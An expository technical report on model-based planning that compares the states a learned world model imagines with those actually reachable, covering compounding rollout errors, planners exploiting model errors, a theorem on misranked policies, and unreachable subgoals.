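# Imagined and Reachable Futures in Model-Based Planning

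## What can happen and what a planner imagines can happen

Model-based planning, used in robotics, control engineering and reinforcement learning, is a way of choosing actions by prediction. An agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, has a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions. It uses the model to predict where different courses of action would lead, then carries out the one whose predicted result scores best. These predictions can include outcomes that are impossible and leave out some that are possible.

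A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. For a robot in a building, it specifies where the robot stands and which doors are open. In each state the agent takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a next state. P(s′ | s, a) is the standard notation for the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. In a deterministic environment, each action in a given state leads to one next state with probability 1. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in each state.

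A *world model* (or just *model*) is what the agent uses to predict the next state from the current state and an action. An engineer can write one by hand, but many recent ones are learned from data. Gao, Yang and Kingston (2026), in *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models*, give the example of a robot that pushes a block across a table. Nobody has an exact formula for the contact, but a model trained on demonstrations can predict where the block will end up. Their model takes camera images and predicts a *latent state*, a compressed internal description of the scene, instead of the next image. Other models are readable programs. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, have a language model write the transition rules as code, starting from ten recorded episodes, and then revise the code where it fits the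 records badly.

To look more than one step ahead, the planner feeds each predicted state back into the model with another action. The resulting chain of states is a *rollout*, and the number of steps it covers is the *horizon*. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes how an error at one step can alter later predictions, particularly once the rollout has moved beyond the model's training data.

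Gao and colleagues' planner grows a tree of rollouts from the current state until a predicted latent state is close enough to the latent state of a goal image. It then executes the first few actions of that branch, observes the scene again and replans. Unlike a classical motion planner, it does not check each motion for collisions, because it represents obstacles only implicitly, through a model that, if accurate, predicts no motion into them. If the model does predict motion through a wall, the search does not remove that branch, and the error cannot be corrected until the planner next observes the real scene.

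### Two sets and two errors

The *reachable set*, R, contains every state that some sequence of actions can lead to in the real environment, from a given start state and in at most k steps. The *imagined set*, M, is defined the same way, except that the model supplies each next state instead of the environment. M includes the model's predictions for every possible choice of actions, even those the planner's search never tries.

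(Control theorists often use an exact time instead. Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2024), in *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, define a reachable set as the states a system can occupy at time t. R as used here is the union of those sets for times 0 to k, which matters if a harm can come and go before the horizon ends.)

A *false positive* is an outcome in M but not in R, meaning the model predicts it but no choice of actions produces it. A *false negative* is an outcome in R but not in M.

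This small example has both reachable and imagined futures. A robot starts at S and must reach a goal room, G. The building also contains a pit, P.

- In truth, S leads to a corridor C. From C, turning left leads to a door D and turning right leads to a ledge L. The ledge leads to P. The door is locked, so trying to open it leaves the robot at D.
- In the model, S leads to C, and turning left at C leads to D. Opening the door leads to G. Turning right at C does nothing.

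Within three steps, R = {S, C, D, L, P} and M = {S, C, D, G}. The goal room is a false positive, and the ledge and the pit are false negatives. A planner with this model returns a plan for reaching G (forward, left, open) that fails at the locked door, and a safety check that searches M for the pit misses it. The robot discovers that the door is locked by trying it, which wastes a little time, but it discovers the ledge by stepping onto it. Turning right is harmless in the model, so nothing in the model would make the planner avoid it.

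Both mistakes have counterparts in published research. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) describes what amounts to the locked-door mistake in general form. Suppose a learned model has the effects of every action right but has none of the preconditions, the facts that must hold before an action works. The model agrees with every trajectory the real system generates, because every action in those trajectories worked. A robot whose records show it walking only through unlocked doors would get a model like this, and nothing in the records would contradict it. The missing ledge has a counterpart in Six and colleagues' experiments, where the real environment lets the agent walk into lava but a program written by the language model forbids the move. A rule against entering lava is presumably sensible as guidance on what an agent should do, but as a description of what can happen, it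 leaves out the outcome that a safety check most needs.

Researchers can compare the predicted and true reachable sets directly only where they know the true dynamics. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, did so in a simulated system. They trained models on data with different amounts of random variation in the recorded actions, then gave each model the same bank of action sequences and had a planner pick the sequence whose predicted endpoint was nearest a goal. With little variation in the data, the predicted reachable set was a distorted version of the true one, and the chosen sequence could end far from its predicted endpoint. As the variation grew, the two sets lined up and the average error at the end of the plan almost disappeared. All the goals in that average were reachable, so the failures came from the models.

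### Which containment a claim needs

In the example, M and R overlap, and neither contains the other. This is the worst case, and a model can be much better without being exact. What counts as better depends on what someone wants to conclude from the model.

The evidence that the agent can reach the goal G is that G appears in M, the set of outcomes the model predicts. This is good evidence if M lies inside R, the set of outcomes the agent can bring about, however much of R is missing from M.

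The claim that the agent cannot fall into the pit rests on P not appearing in M, and this time the inference requires R to lie inside M. The imagined set then contains everything that can happen, so an outcome missing from it cannot happen. Impossible outcomes in M do not invalidate this inference, though they may cause false alarms.

Two partial repairs of the model show that the requirements can be met separately. The first locks the door but still omits the ledge. The second adds the ledge and the pit but leaves the door unlocked.

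| Model | Imagined set M | M inside R? | R inside M? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | {S, C, D, G} | no | no |
| Door repaired | {S, C, D} | yes | no |
| Ledge repaired | {S, C, D, G, L, P} | no | yes |

If only the model's error about the door is corrected, the robot can reach every destination the planner offers, but it can still walk off the ledge. Correcting only the error about the ledge makes the model include every danger within three steps, but the planner still sends the robot to a locked door. Asking whether a model is "accurate" does not distinguish between these two errors, and a single error score could easily rate the two corrected models about the same.

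No single claim requires full containment. For the goal claim, it is enough that G is not a false positive, and for the pit claim, it is enough that P is not a false negative. People aim for containment because they usually want to use a model to answer many questions, including some they have not thought of yet.

Research on symbolic planning has names for the two properties. Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, call a learned model *sound* if each of its transitions (a state, an action and the state that follows) is also a transition of the true system, and *complete* if it includes every true transition. They count false positives and false negatives over transitions, while this report counts them over outcomes, but the same reasoning applies. Plans from a sound model work in reality, but the model may miss other plans that would also work. A complete model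 may produce plans that fail, but it includes every plan that works, so if it has no route to the pit, no route exists.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone with a useless model. As Aineto and Scala note, a model in which no action is ever applicable is sound, because its imagined set contains only the start state, which is reachable. A model in which any action might lead anywhere is complete but rules nothing out. The interesting question is how close a model's imagined set can get to R while the model stays sound or complete. In *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, Stern and Juba (2017) approached R from below, using a conservative model whose plans are guaranteed to reach the goal but which sometimes yields no plan where one exists.

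Aineto and Scala propose keeping two models, one sound and one complete. The agent can reach G if G is in the sound model's imagined set, and cannot reach it if G is missing from the complete model's. If G is in the complete model's set but not the sound model's, the data do not settle whether the agent can reach it. An observed success can enlarge the sound model, an observed failure (such as a door that would not open) can trim the complete one, and with enough demonstrations both converge on the true model. The proofs assume that the learner observes states fully, that actions are deterministic, and that the true system fits the form of model under consideration. A camera-driven robot usually meets none of these conditions.

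*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) observes that planners often assume, without stating it, that the agent can reach whatever its model can generate, which means that M lies inside R. Control engineers focus on the reverse containment, R inside M. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) calls this "reachset conformance" and requires it before a safety result about a model may count as a result about the machine. The evidence is also lopsided, because one real trip into G shows that G is reachable, but no number of trips that miss G shows that it is unreachable.

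The sets R and M record where an agent can end up, but not how it gets there. Suppose a third model represents the building correctly except that it swaps left and right at C. Its imagined set is exactly R, so both containments hold. But a planner using this model to reach the door will turn right, onto the ledge.

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into its definition of a hallucinated prediction. For a given state and action, the states reachable under that action form a subset of the states reachable under any action. A prediction outside the larger set is an unreachable state, such as one where the agent has passed through a wall. A prediction inside the larger set but outside the smaller one is an incorrect action outcome, meaning that the state is reachable, but not by taking that action. In one rollout through a simulated maze, the imagined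 agent had drifted by step 17 to a part of the maze that the real agent never visited under the same actions, though that part may well be reachable by another route.

Trusting a particular plan requires the containment to hold for every transition, which is how Aineto and Scala define soundness. Containment of the transitions implies containment of the sets, but the converse fails, as the swapped corridor shows.

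### Whose policy, from which state, and how likely

"Reachable" has so far meant reachable by some choice of actions. An agent with a fixed policy makes only some of those choices. If the robot's policy always turns left at C, the states it will actually visit within three steps are S, C and D, and the pit is not among them. Zhao and colleagues put the policy into the definition: a target is feasible within τ steps if the given policy, started from the given state, has a probability above zero of getting there in time. (They use this to test subgoals.)

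The states reachable under the agent's own policy are a subset of those reachable under some policy. Claims about avoiding a state are therefore stronger when they cover every policy. Showing that no choice of actions leads to the pit is harder than showing that the current policy avoids it, but the result still holds when the agent changes its policy, which a planning agent does whenever it replans or updates its model. For claims about reaching a goal G, the agent's own policy is the better test, because the agent might never take a route that exists under some other policy.

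Whether a target can be reached also depends on the start state. Zhao and colleagues distinguish targets that do not exist in the environment from targets that exist but cannot be reached from the agent's current state. In their test game, an agent collects a sword and a shield and can never drop either one. Once it has the sword, it cannot return to any state without the sword, though those states are valid in the game. The goal room G is also a target of the second kind. It is a real room, a robot could start inside it, and a predicted image of it would look normal. Inspecting the prediction alone will not expose the error, which is that the robot cannot get to G from its start state.

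Reachability also depends on the horizon. With a horizon of two steps, the pit is not reachable from S. But once the robot moves to C and the planner looks two steps ahead again, the pit is reachable. The first result was correct, but it covered only two steps from S. Planners that execute a few actions and then replan, as Gao and colleagues' does, have a new reachable set each time they replan, so anyone claiming that such a planner is safe has to specify how many steps the claim covers and from which states.

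Random environments need one more change, because nearly everything "can happen" in them. Liu and colleagues give the simplest case, a system whose next state is its current state plus Gaussian noise (the bell curve, whose tails never reach zero). After one step, the system could be anywhere in the state space. Jafarpour, Liu and Chen (2024), in *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems*, make the same point for continuous time, where pure noise makes the entire state space reachable after any interval, however short. A learned model that outputs a Gaussian prediction gives every region some probability, whatever the real world is like, so M is the whole space. R then lies inside M automatically, and the model rules out no harm.

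The remedy is to set a threshold p and count an outcome as reachable only if the agent can bring it about with at least that probability within the horizon. *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (2022) treats reachability as a matter of the maximum and minimum achievable probability of reaching a target set. Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, so that a robot turning left at C ends up on the ledge one time in twenty, and the ledge always leads to the pit. The robot falls in with probability 1 if it turns right, which is the maximum, and with probability 0.05 if it turns left, which is the minimum for any policy that moves on from C. For the policy that turns left, the pit is reachable at a threshold of 0.01 but not at 0.1.

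In the deterministic case, a sound model guarantees that its plans will work, but on the slippery floor it doesn't. A model that predicts "left leads to the door" and omits the slip is still sound, because it contains only true transitions, yet its plan for reaching the door ends in the pit one time in twenty.

With thresholds in place, showing that the agent can reach a goal with probability at least 0.9 requires a lower bound on that probability, and showing that a harm has probability below 0.001 requires an upper bound, so the model must not overstate the first probability or understate the second. The thresholds differ because people want goals to be likely and harms to be rare, so one planner may need two versions of each set. *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2024) gives conditions that yield lower and upper bounds, over a finite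 horizon, on the probability of leaving a safe set and on the probability of reaching a target while staying safe on the way.

Control theory uses a similar name for a different object. Liu and colleagues define a *δ-probabilistic reachable set* as a region that contains the state at a given time with probability at least 1 − δ, for every permitted choice of starting state and inputs. If the region does not overlap the pit, the chance of being in the pit at that time is at most δ. Over k such time steps, the chance of being in the pit at least once is at most kδ. The region is not unique, since any region that contains it also qualifies, and it is not the set of states that the agent can reach with probability at least δ.

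Suppose a skidding robot comes to rest in one of 100 floor cells, each with probability 0.01. At a threshold of 0.05, no single cell counts as reachable, although a region that contains the robot with probability 0.95 must include at least 95 of them. If all 100 cells lie in the pit, the robot is certain to fall, but a check that tests each cell separately does not detect the danger. The threshold must therefore apply to the total probability of all states that count as being in the pit. Testing states separately also fails in a continuous space with Gaussian noise, because each exact point has probability zero.

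## How models predict impossible futures and why planners choose them

The unlocked door in the robot's model was a single wrong fact, which a programmer might have entered by mistake. Learned models usually make impossible predictions for a different reason. A typical training procedure compares the model's predicted next state with the actual next state in each recorded transition, then adjusts the model to reduce the *mean squared error*, the average of the squared distances between the two. A model can have a very low mean squared error and still predict things that cannot happen.

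### Walls, averages and missing failures

Suppose a robot moves along a track with a thin wall at 50 cm, and its forward action carries it 20 cm unless the wall stops it. From 45 cm it ends up at 50. From just past the wall, at 51 cm, it ends up at 71. The true next position therefore jumps by about 20 cm as the starting position crosses the wall. Neural networks of the usual kind compute continuous functions, which cannot jump, so the model's prediction has to climb from 50 to 71 over some stretch of starting positions. If that stretch runs from 49 to 51 cm and the climb is a straight line, the model predicts that a robot starting at 49.5 cm will end up at about 55 cm, on the other side of the wall. (A lucky fit could put the whole climb on the far side, but nothing in the training pushes it there.)

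If the starting positions in the training data are spread evenly from 0 to 100 cm, and the model is exact everywhere else, its root mean squared error is about 0.8 cm, which looks small for a 20 cm movement. Yet the model predicts that the robot will pass through the wall if it first stops within a centimetre of it. From 55 cm onwards the predictions are correct again, because a robot that was really there would move freely, so one wrong step leads to a long and accurate prediction about a place the robot can't reach.

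Real models make errors in exactly these places. Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, trained networks on five simulated bodies. The predicted motion looked plausible overall, but a walking figure sank slightly into the floor and the edges of a cup were inaccurate.

Averaging produces impossible predictions too. Suppose a robot approaching a pillar goes left (−1) half the time and right (+1) half the time, depending on something missing from the model's inputs, such as which wheel has more grip. If the model must output a single prediction m, its expected squared error is (m − 1)²/2 + (m + 1)²/2, which equals m² + 1. Predicting either real outcome gives an error of 2, while predicting 0, the middle of the pillar, gives an error of 1, so training favours an outcome that never happens. A model that outputs a bell curve has the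 same problem, since the best-fitting curve has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its peak is inside the pillar. The model needs a way to put probability on two separate outcomes.

Another source is training data with too few failures. *MiraBench* (2026), a set of tests for robot world models, describes a recorded attempt in which a robot tried to lift a milk carton and failed. When the video model Wan2.2 generated the same episode, it showed the robot grasping the carton cleanly and lifting it, with no visible flaw. *MiraBench* attributes this to the model having seen mostly successful manipulation during training, which led it to produce the usual ending instead of the actual one, as in the locked door example.

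Adding failures to the training data can reduce a model's optimism, but it is easy to overdo. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tested a crude version that labelled every replay with altered actions as a failure, including 580 that had succeeded. The model became less optimistic in training, but the value it gave to successful actions also fell, to 0.147. On new cases, the gap between its values for successful and failing actions was only 0.103, compared with 0.282 for the paper's own method. Such a model makes fewer false positives but more false negatives. Even the paper's own method had no statistically established benefit when used to pick the best of several candidate actions.

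### How errors grow along a rollout

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) divides a typical learned model into an encoder, which turns an observation into a latent state, a dynamics network, which predicts the next latent state, and a decoder, which turns latent states back into images. Each part can fail separately on inputs unlike its training data, and an early failure carries into everything after it and grows. Decoder errors don't affect a planner that works entirely in latent states, as Gao and colleagues' does, but a bad encoding is a serious problem because the whole rollout starts from it.

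The dynamics network then runs once per step, each time on its own previous output. Suppose each predicted transition has an independent 2% chance of being unreal, meaning that the environment could not make it. The chance that a 50-step rollout contains no unreal transitions is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, so about 64% of 50-step rollouts contain at least one. The figure is 6% at 3 steps, 26% at 15 steps, and 87% at 100 steps. Reducing the figure to 10% at 50 steps would require an error rate of about 0.2% per step.

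The weak part of this calculation is its assumption that errors are independent. Errors cluster around walls and contacts, so rollouts that never touch anything may be nearly all free of errors while those that do are mostly wrong, and the overall share could be well below 64%. But after one unreal transition, the next input may resemble nothing in the training data, making further errors likely. The 64% also includes rollouts that would fail as plans but end in reachable states, since an unreal transition can land in a state that the agent could reach by another route.

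A rollout can also end far from the real trajectory when the error at each step is small. Suppose each prediction adds an error of 1 mm, and the motion multiplies the existing error by a factor L at each step. After k steps the error can reach 1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹ millimetres. Over 50 steps, that is about 10 mm if L is 0.9, 50 mm if L is 1, and nearly 1.2 metres if L is 1.1. Contact makes L very large for a moment, since a millimetre's difference in where a ball hits a rim can send it in a very different direction. In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) report from their work with physical robots that the predicted and real trajectories can separate quickly after a contact, even when the one-step error is small.

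Some errors lead a rollout into states that cannot exist. Many simulated tasks describe the angle of a pole by its sine and cosine, whose squares must add up to 1. A learned model can output 0.8 for both, which corresponds to no angle. All the training data satisfy the constraint, so training does not determine what the model predicts from such a state. Lutter and colleagues describe the model's behaviour there as random, and add that planners very commonly exploit this randomness to obtain high predicted rewards. One remedy is to add noise to the inputs during training, so that the model learns to return from slightly impossible states to possible ones. When they used stochastic models, which output a bell curve, Lutter and colleagues could not solve the ball-and-cup task without this noise.

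Another remedy is to train on short rollouts instead of single steps, so that the model learns to predict from its own outputs. Lutter and colleagues found that training rollouts of 3 to 5 steps worked best, even though their planner typically planned 50 or more steps ahead. When they trained on longer rollouts, the prediction error kept falling, but the planner also earned less reward in two of the tasks. Ibarz and colleagues also recommend shorter planning horizons and frequent replanning, which give the error less time to grow.

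### Why the search finds the errors

A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value, so an error that inflates a plan's value makes the planner more likely to pick it. If it picked plans at random instead, it would encounter the model's errors only about as often as they occur.

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that all have a true value of 0, and the model misjudges each one by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model is not optimistic on average, but the best-looking plan appears to be worth about 3.2, the expected maximum of 1,000 such errors. This overestimate grows with the number of plans compared, from about 1.5 with 10 plans to 2.5 with 100 and 3.9 with 10,000. Decision analysts call this overestimation of the chosen plan the *optimizer's curse*.

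A plan that turns out worse than predicted is not necessarily a bad choice, though. Suppose the true values of the plans also vary, with standard deviation 1 around 0. The best-looking of the 1,000 plans now appears to be worth about 4.6 but is really worth about 2.3. That is half of what the model predicted, but it is still much better than a typical plan, and a planner with the same information could not expect to do better.

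The problem is worse when the model is accurate about some plans and inaccurate about others. Suppose 990 plans stay in familiar situations, where the true value is 1 and the model's errors have standard deviation 0.1. The other 10 lead to unfamiliar situations, where the true value is 0 and the errors have standard deviation 2. The highest predicted value among the familiar plans will be about 1.3, and at least one of the unfamiliar plans will exceed that about 95% of the time. The planner will therefore nearly always choose from the 1% of plans where the model is least accurate, and get a true value of 0 instead of 1.

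Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019), in *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, describe this mechanism in neural networks, whose predictions are prone to error outside the training data. They give the example of Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. After five episodes of training, their optimiser found action sequences for which the model predicted high rewards, but executing them produced much lower rewards. When they added a penalty for transitions unlike the training data, the predicted and real rewards stayed close together. This is good evidence that the search caused the gap by moving away from the training data, since model error alone would have produced a gap with the penalty too.

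This is usually called *model exploitation*. Ibarz and colleagues describe it as the optimisation finding parts of the state space where the model is wrongly optimistic. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), the term became common after papers by Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018 and by Janner and colleagues in 2019, but researchers were already discussing "model bias" and "compounding error" in the early 2010s, and control theorists before that.

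An agent that trains its policy on imagined rollouts can exploit a model just as a planner that searches afresh at every step can, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well in those rollouts. *HaWMPO* (2026) compares several ways of training a robot policy inside a fixed world model, on simulated manipulation tasks. The original policy succeeded 48.7% of the time. An existing method of training in the model, WMPO, raised this to 56.8%, and the paper's own method, which gives less weight to rollouts that look unreliable, raised it to 63.7%. If the weighting made the difference, false rollouts had limited WMPO's success rate, but training in the imperfect model was still much better than not training in it.

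### A ball through the bottom of a cup

For each of five tasks, Lutter and colleagues ran the same kind of planner with a learned model and, as a control, with the simulator itself in place of the learned model. The simulator makes no prediction errors in a simulated world, so any difference in the results comes from the learned model. The researchers tuned the planner's settings on the simulator and then kept them fixed. They trained the learned model on 500 episodes per task, recorded from a separate agent at five stages of its training, so the data included both random and skilled behaviour.

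In four of the tasks, the planner earned only slightly less reward with the learned models than with the simulator, and its plans mostly looked sensible. Every model failed at the fifth task, which used a humanoid figure. The planner found action sequences that made the humanoid float in mid-air in the models' predictions, and it overestimated the reward at nearly every time step.

Their most telling case comes from a task that worked, in which the agent has to swing a ball on a string into a cup. The planner often tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. When the researchers ran the model forward without a planner, it correctly predicted that the ball and the cup would collide. But the planner tried 200 action sequences each time it replanned, and it found one for which the model predicted no collision. The planner was in effect searching for the model's errors, which ordinary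 trajectories seldom encounter, just as they seldom start in the centimetre of track where the robot's model fails.

Lutter and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the planner's exploitation of the model's errors, not the modelling of contact. This seems to slightly understate the model's faults. A model that handles every ordinary collision but fails on a few unusual ones is still wrong about contact, and an exact model would have had no errors to exploit. But they are right that an ordinary test would have missed the problem, because such a test draws its cases from the data and the planner does not.

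Prediction error was generally a poor guide to planning performance. In the ball-and-cup task, the planner earned a high reward only with a model that used coarse time steps, even though that model's error was about ten times larger than that of models with finer steps. The proposed explanation is that the ball's exact path after a collision hardly matters, but a small error that lets the ball pass through the cup's wall does more harm than a large error almost anywhere else.

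When the planner used the simulator as its model, it rarely expected more reward than it received. With the learned models it often did, particularly in tasks where two moving bodies touch. Outside the humanoid task, however, the most common difference between expected and received reward was about zero. In these tasks, the planner exploited the models' errors often enough to notice, but this did not usually ruin the result.

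### When a model ranks policies the wrong way round

Experiments can show that some models are exploitable, but not whether a slightly wrong model could ever avoid it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* turns this into a mathematical question. Let J(π) be the value of a policy π in the environment, meaning the total reward it earns on average. Later rewards count for less: a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its full amount, where γ is a number below 1. Let Ĵ(π) be the value of the same policy in the model. The two are *exploitable* on a given set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

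J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

In other words, reality ranks π above π′ and the model ranks them the other way round.

For example, suppose the robot with the locked door gains 1 for reaching the goal room and loses 0.1 for every move, ignoring discounting. In the model, the policy "forward, left, open" is worth 0.7 and staying at the start is worth 0. In reality, the first policy is worth −0.3, so the ranking reverses. If moves have no penalty, both policies are worth 0 in reality. The model still predicts that the robot reaches the goal room, which is impossible, but this pair doesn't count as exploitation because the two policies are equally good in reality.

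Exploitation can also happen without false positives, because a model can reverse the ranking of two actions by being wrong about which action leads where. The model that swaps left and right at the corridor has no false positives, but it ranks turning right, towards the pit, above turning left.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an *open set*. A policy that chooses partly at random can be written as a table giving the probability of each action in each state. A set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy that gives every action a positive probability, along with every policy whose probabilities differ only slightly from that policy's. On any such set, a model and an environment are exploitable unless one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank the policies identically.

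The proof uses the fact that a policy's value changes smoothly with its probabilities. At each policy, there is a direction of steepest improvement in the environment and one in the model. If these directions differ at some policy in the open set, some small adjustment increases the value in the environment and decreases it in the model. The policies before and after the adjustment form a reversed pair. If the directions agree throughout the open set, they agree for all policies, because values are ratios of polynomials in the probabilities, and such ratios cannot agree in one region and differ in another. All policies then have the same ranking in the environment and the model, which the theorem excludes.

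The result is less alarming than the paper's title suggests. Any two different rankings disagree about some pair of policies, either because they order the pair in opposite ways or because one ranks them equally and the other does not. The theorem adds that if the set of policies is rich enough, at least one pair must be reversed. An inaccurate model can also still rank policies correctly. In one of the paper's examples, the model mixes the true probabilities with 30% pure chance, but it correctly orders a family of policies that differ only in how often they take one of two actions.

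The paper shows that reversals are not limited to bad policies that a sensible planner would never consider. The theorem also holds for the set of policies whose value is within some margin of the best, however small the margin, and for policies that are nearly deterministic. But if the margin refers to values in the real environment, any two policies in the first set differ by at most that margin, so a planner that chooses the wrong one loses no more than that. The theorem guarantees a reversal on these sets but doesn't establish its size.

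The proof fails for a planner that compares 200 action sequences, because the planner is choosing from a finite set and cannot make small adjustments. Finite sets do provide a guarantee for the related problem of *reward hacking*, in which an agent optimises a flawed reward instead of a flawed model. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under some mild conditions, every finite set of policies has a flawed reward that ranks the policies differently from the true reward without reversing any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this guarantee does not carry over to flawed models.

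Its counterexample has two states, two actions and three policies. One action earns a reward of 1 in the first state, and the other earns 1 in the second state. One policy picks the rewarded action in both states, so it earns 1 at every step, whichever state it reaches. Another always picks the unrewarded action and earns 0. The third picks the rewarded action in only one state, so it earns something in between. Every possible model ranks the three policies in this order.

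This shows that the guarantee fails, but it is not an example of exploitation, because a planner choosing among these three policies would choose correctly with any model. Other finite sets are exploitable, including the robot's set of just two policies, staying put and trying the locked door. The paper leaves open which conditions would make a finite set safe.

### How far ahead a model can safely plan

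Because the definition counts even the tiniest reversal, the paper also gives a version with a tolerance e. A model and an environment are *e-exploitable* if π is better than π′ by more than e in the environment, but worse by more than e in the model. Whether this can happen depends on how accurate the model is and how far ahead rewards count.

The measure of accuracy, d, is the worst-case difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the model and the environment give to any event at the next step. The measure of distance is the *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), which is the total discounted reward a policy would collect by earning 1 at every step forever. It is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99, but the planner still counts rewards beyond that many steps.

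For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no e-exploitation is possible if the effective horizon is at most

H = [(1 + e) + √((1 − e)² + 4e/d)] / 2.

With e = 1 and d = 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, so H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11. The paper also gives a rougher rule, √(e/d), which gives 10 here. At an effective horizon of 11, a policy can earn at most 11, so a model whose probabilities are never off by more than one percentage point can't confidently rank two policies in the wrong order by more than an eleventh of the maximum.

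The formula comes from a known bound on how much a policy's value can differ between the model and the environment. If h is the effective horizon, the difference is at most B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)d). Both gaps in the definition can exceed e only if the model's errors about the two policies add up to more than 2e, which requires at least one error to exceed e. This cannot happen if B is no larger than e. H is the horizon at which B equals e. For h = 11 and d = 0.01, B = 11 − 11/1.1 = 1.

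The bound grows quickly beyond the safe horizon. At an effective horizon of 100, with the same d of 0.01, B is about 50, and the paper gives an example that reaches it. An agent earns 1 per step in a good state and nothing in a bad state that it can never leave. One action always keeps it in the good state, and the other sends it to the bad state 1% of the time. The model swaps the effects of the two actions. Its probabilities are never wrong by more than one percentage point, but a planner that relies on it chooses the risky action and earns about 50 on average instead of 100. To reduce the tolerance to 1 at this horizon, the model's probabilities would have to be accurate to about one part in 10,000.

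The same formula applies to the earlier calculation about rollouts. A model with a 2% chance of an unreal transition at each step has a d of at least 0.02. With e = 1, its safe horizon is at most about 8, well below 50.

A serious weakness of the formula in practice is that d is a worst case over all states and actions, so the average error on recorded data is a poor guide to it. In the locked door example, d has its maximum value of 1, because the model is certain that opening the door leads to G and in reality it never does. For e = 1 the safe horizon is then 2, however accurate the rest of the model is. The theory assumes a finite number of states, and the same measure would be even less useful for continuous ones. A deterministic model that predicts a position one millimetre off gives probability 1 to a point where the environment gives probability 0, so d is 1 even though the prediction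 is excellent. The formula explains well why small errors matter more over long horizons, but few people who train robot models could find a useful value of d to put into it.

### From misranked policies to bad choices

The theorem proves that the set contains a reversed pair, but not that the planner chooses badly. Suppose three policies have true values of 10, 2 and 1, and the model estimates them at 9, 1 and 2. The model is exploitable because it reverses the last two, but the planner still picks the best policy.

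The safe horizon has the opposite limitation, because staying within it doesn't keep the planner's loss below e. A model might give the worse of two policies a value that is higher by less than e. The definition ignores gaps this small, but the planner still takes the policy with the higher predicted value and loses the real difference between them. The bound B limits that loss. The model can overestimate the chosen policy's value by at most B and underestimate the best policy's value by at most B, so the planner loses at most 2B. In the example with a horizon of 11, the loss can be up to 2, twice the tolerance.

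Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, compared the predicted returns of the plans their planner chose with the returns it actually earned. They did this on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated task in which an agent has to swing a two-link pendulum upright. The planner makes five slightly different versions of what a learned policy would do and improves each one by following the gradient of the predicted return. It executes the first action of the best version and then plans again. The variant they measured uses the world model of an agent called Dreamer and looks 15 steps ahead. Across three training runs with ten test episodes each, they found only small differences between predicted and actual returns, and they suggest that the short horizon and constant replanning are the reason.

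Given the optimizer's curse, another possible reason is that this planner searches very little. It evaluates the model 75 times per decision, while two of the planners it was tested against do so 120,000 times, and its candidates stay close to a policy the agent has already practised. It therefore has far fewer chances to find a plan that the model mistakenly overrates. In tests of another variant, Spieler and Behnke found that looking further ahead or optimising for more iterations made performance worse in some environments, and they suggest that model inaccuracy may be responsible.

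Acrobot Swingup is also a fairly easy test of whether a planner exploits its model's errors. The pendulum's motion is chaotic, but it involves no contacts, which is where Lutter and colleagues saw the most trouble. In Spieler and Behnke's main evaluation, this variant earned an average return of only 147 on a scale that goes up to 1,000, so the model was correctly predicting modest results. They acknowledge that their models of other environments might not be as accurate. The comparison also covers only plans that the planner chose, so it can't reveal a better plan that the model undervalued.

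## Subgoals that cannot be reached

Looking only a few steps ahead and replanning often gives a model's errors less time to grow, but a planner that looks 15 steps ahead can't find its way to a goal 200 steps away. Some planners instead generate a few states for the agent to pass through, known as *subgoals* or waypoints, and leave the travel between them to a policy that has learned to reach nearby states. With a subgoal every 20 steps, a 200-step route needs about ten predictions instead of 200.

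Subgoals are particularly useful when heading straight for the goal leads to a dead end. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* compares planners on a deceptive navigation task with two rooms and a distant door. Among planners that evaluated options by a single score computed from latent states, the best achieved 26.5%, while planning through waypoints achieved between 78.8% and 92.7%.

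A rollout specifies an action for every step, but a subgoal specifies only where the agent should be. This is a weakness because a learned generator can produce subgoals that the agent can't reach.

### How one bad subgoal spoils a chain

Suppose a robot has to get to the other side of a long wall, and the way round takes 30 moves. The generator proposes a position inside the wall as a subgoal. This position looks much like others a few moves away, so the planner estimates four moves to reach it and four more to reach the goal. The planner chooses this eight-move route because it seems shorter than any real one, and the robot gets stuck at the wall.

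LEAP, a planner from 2019, searches over whole chains of subgoals. The version that Zhao and colleagues tested for *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* starts with 512 candidate chains, keeps the ones that look shortest, generates variations on them, and repeats this for ten rounds. The policy then heads for the first subgoal of the chosen chain. A chain is useless if even one of its subgoals cannot be reached.

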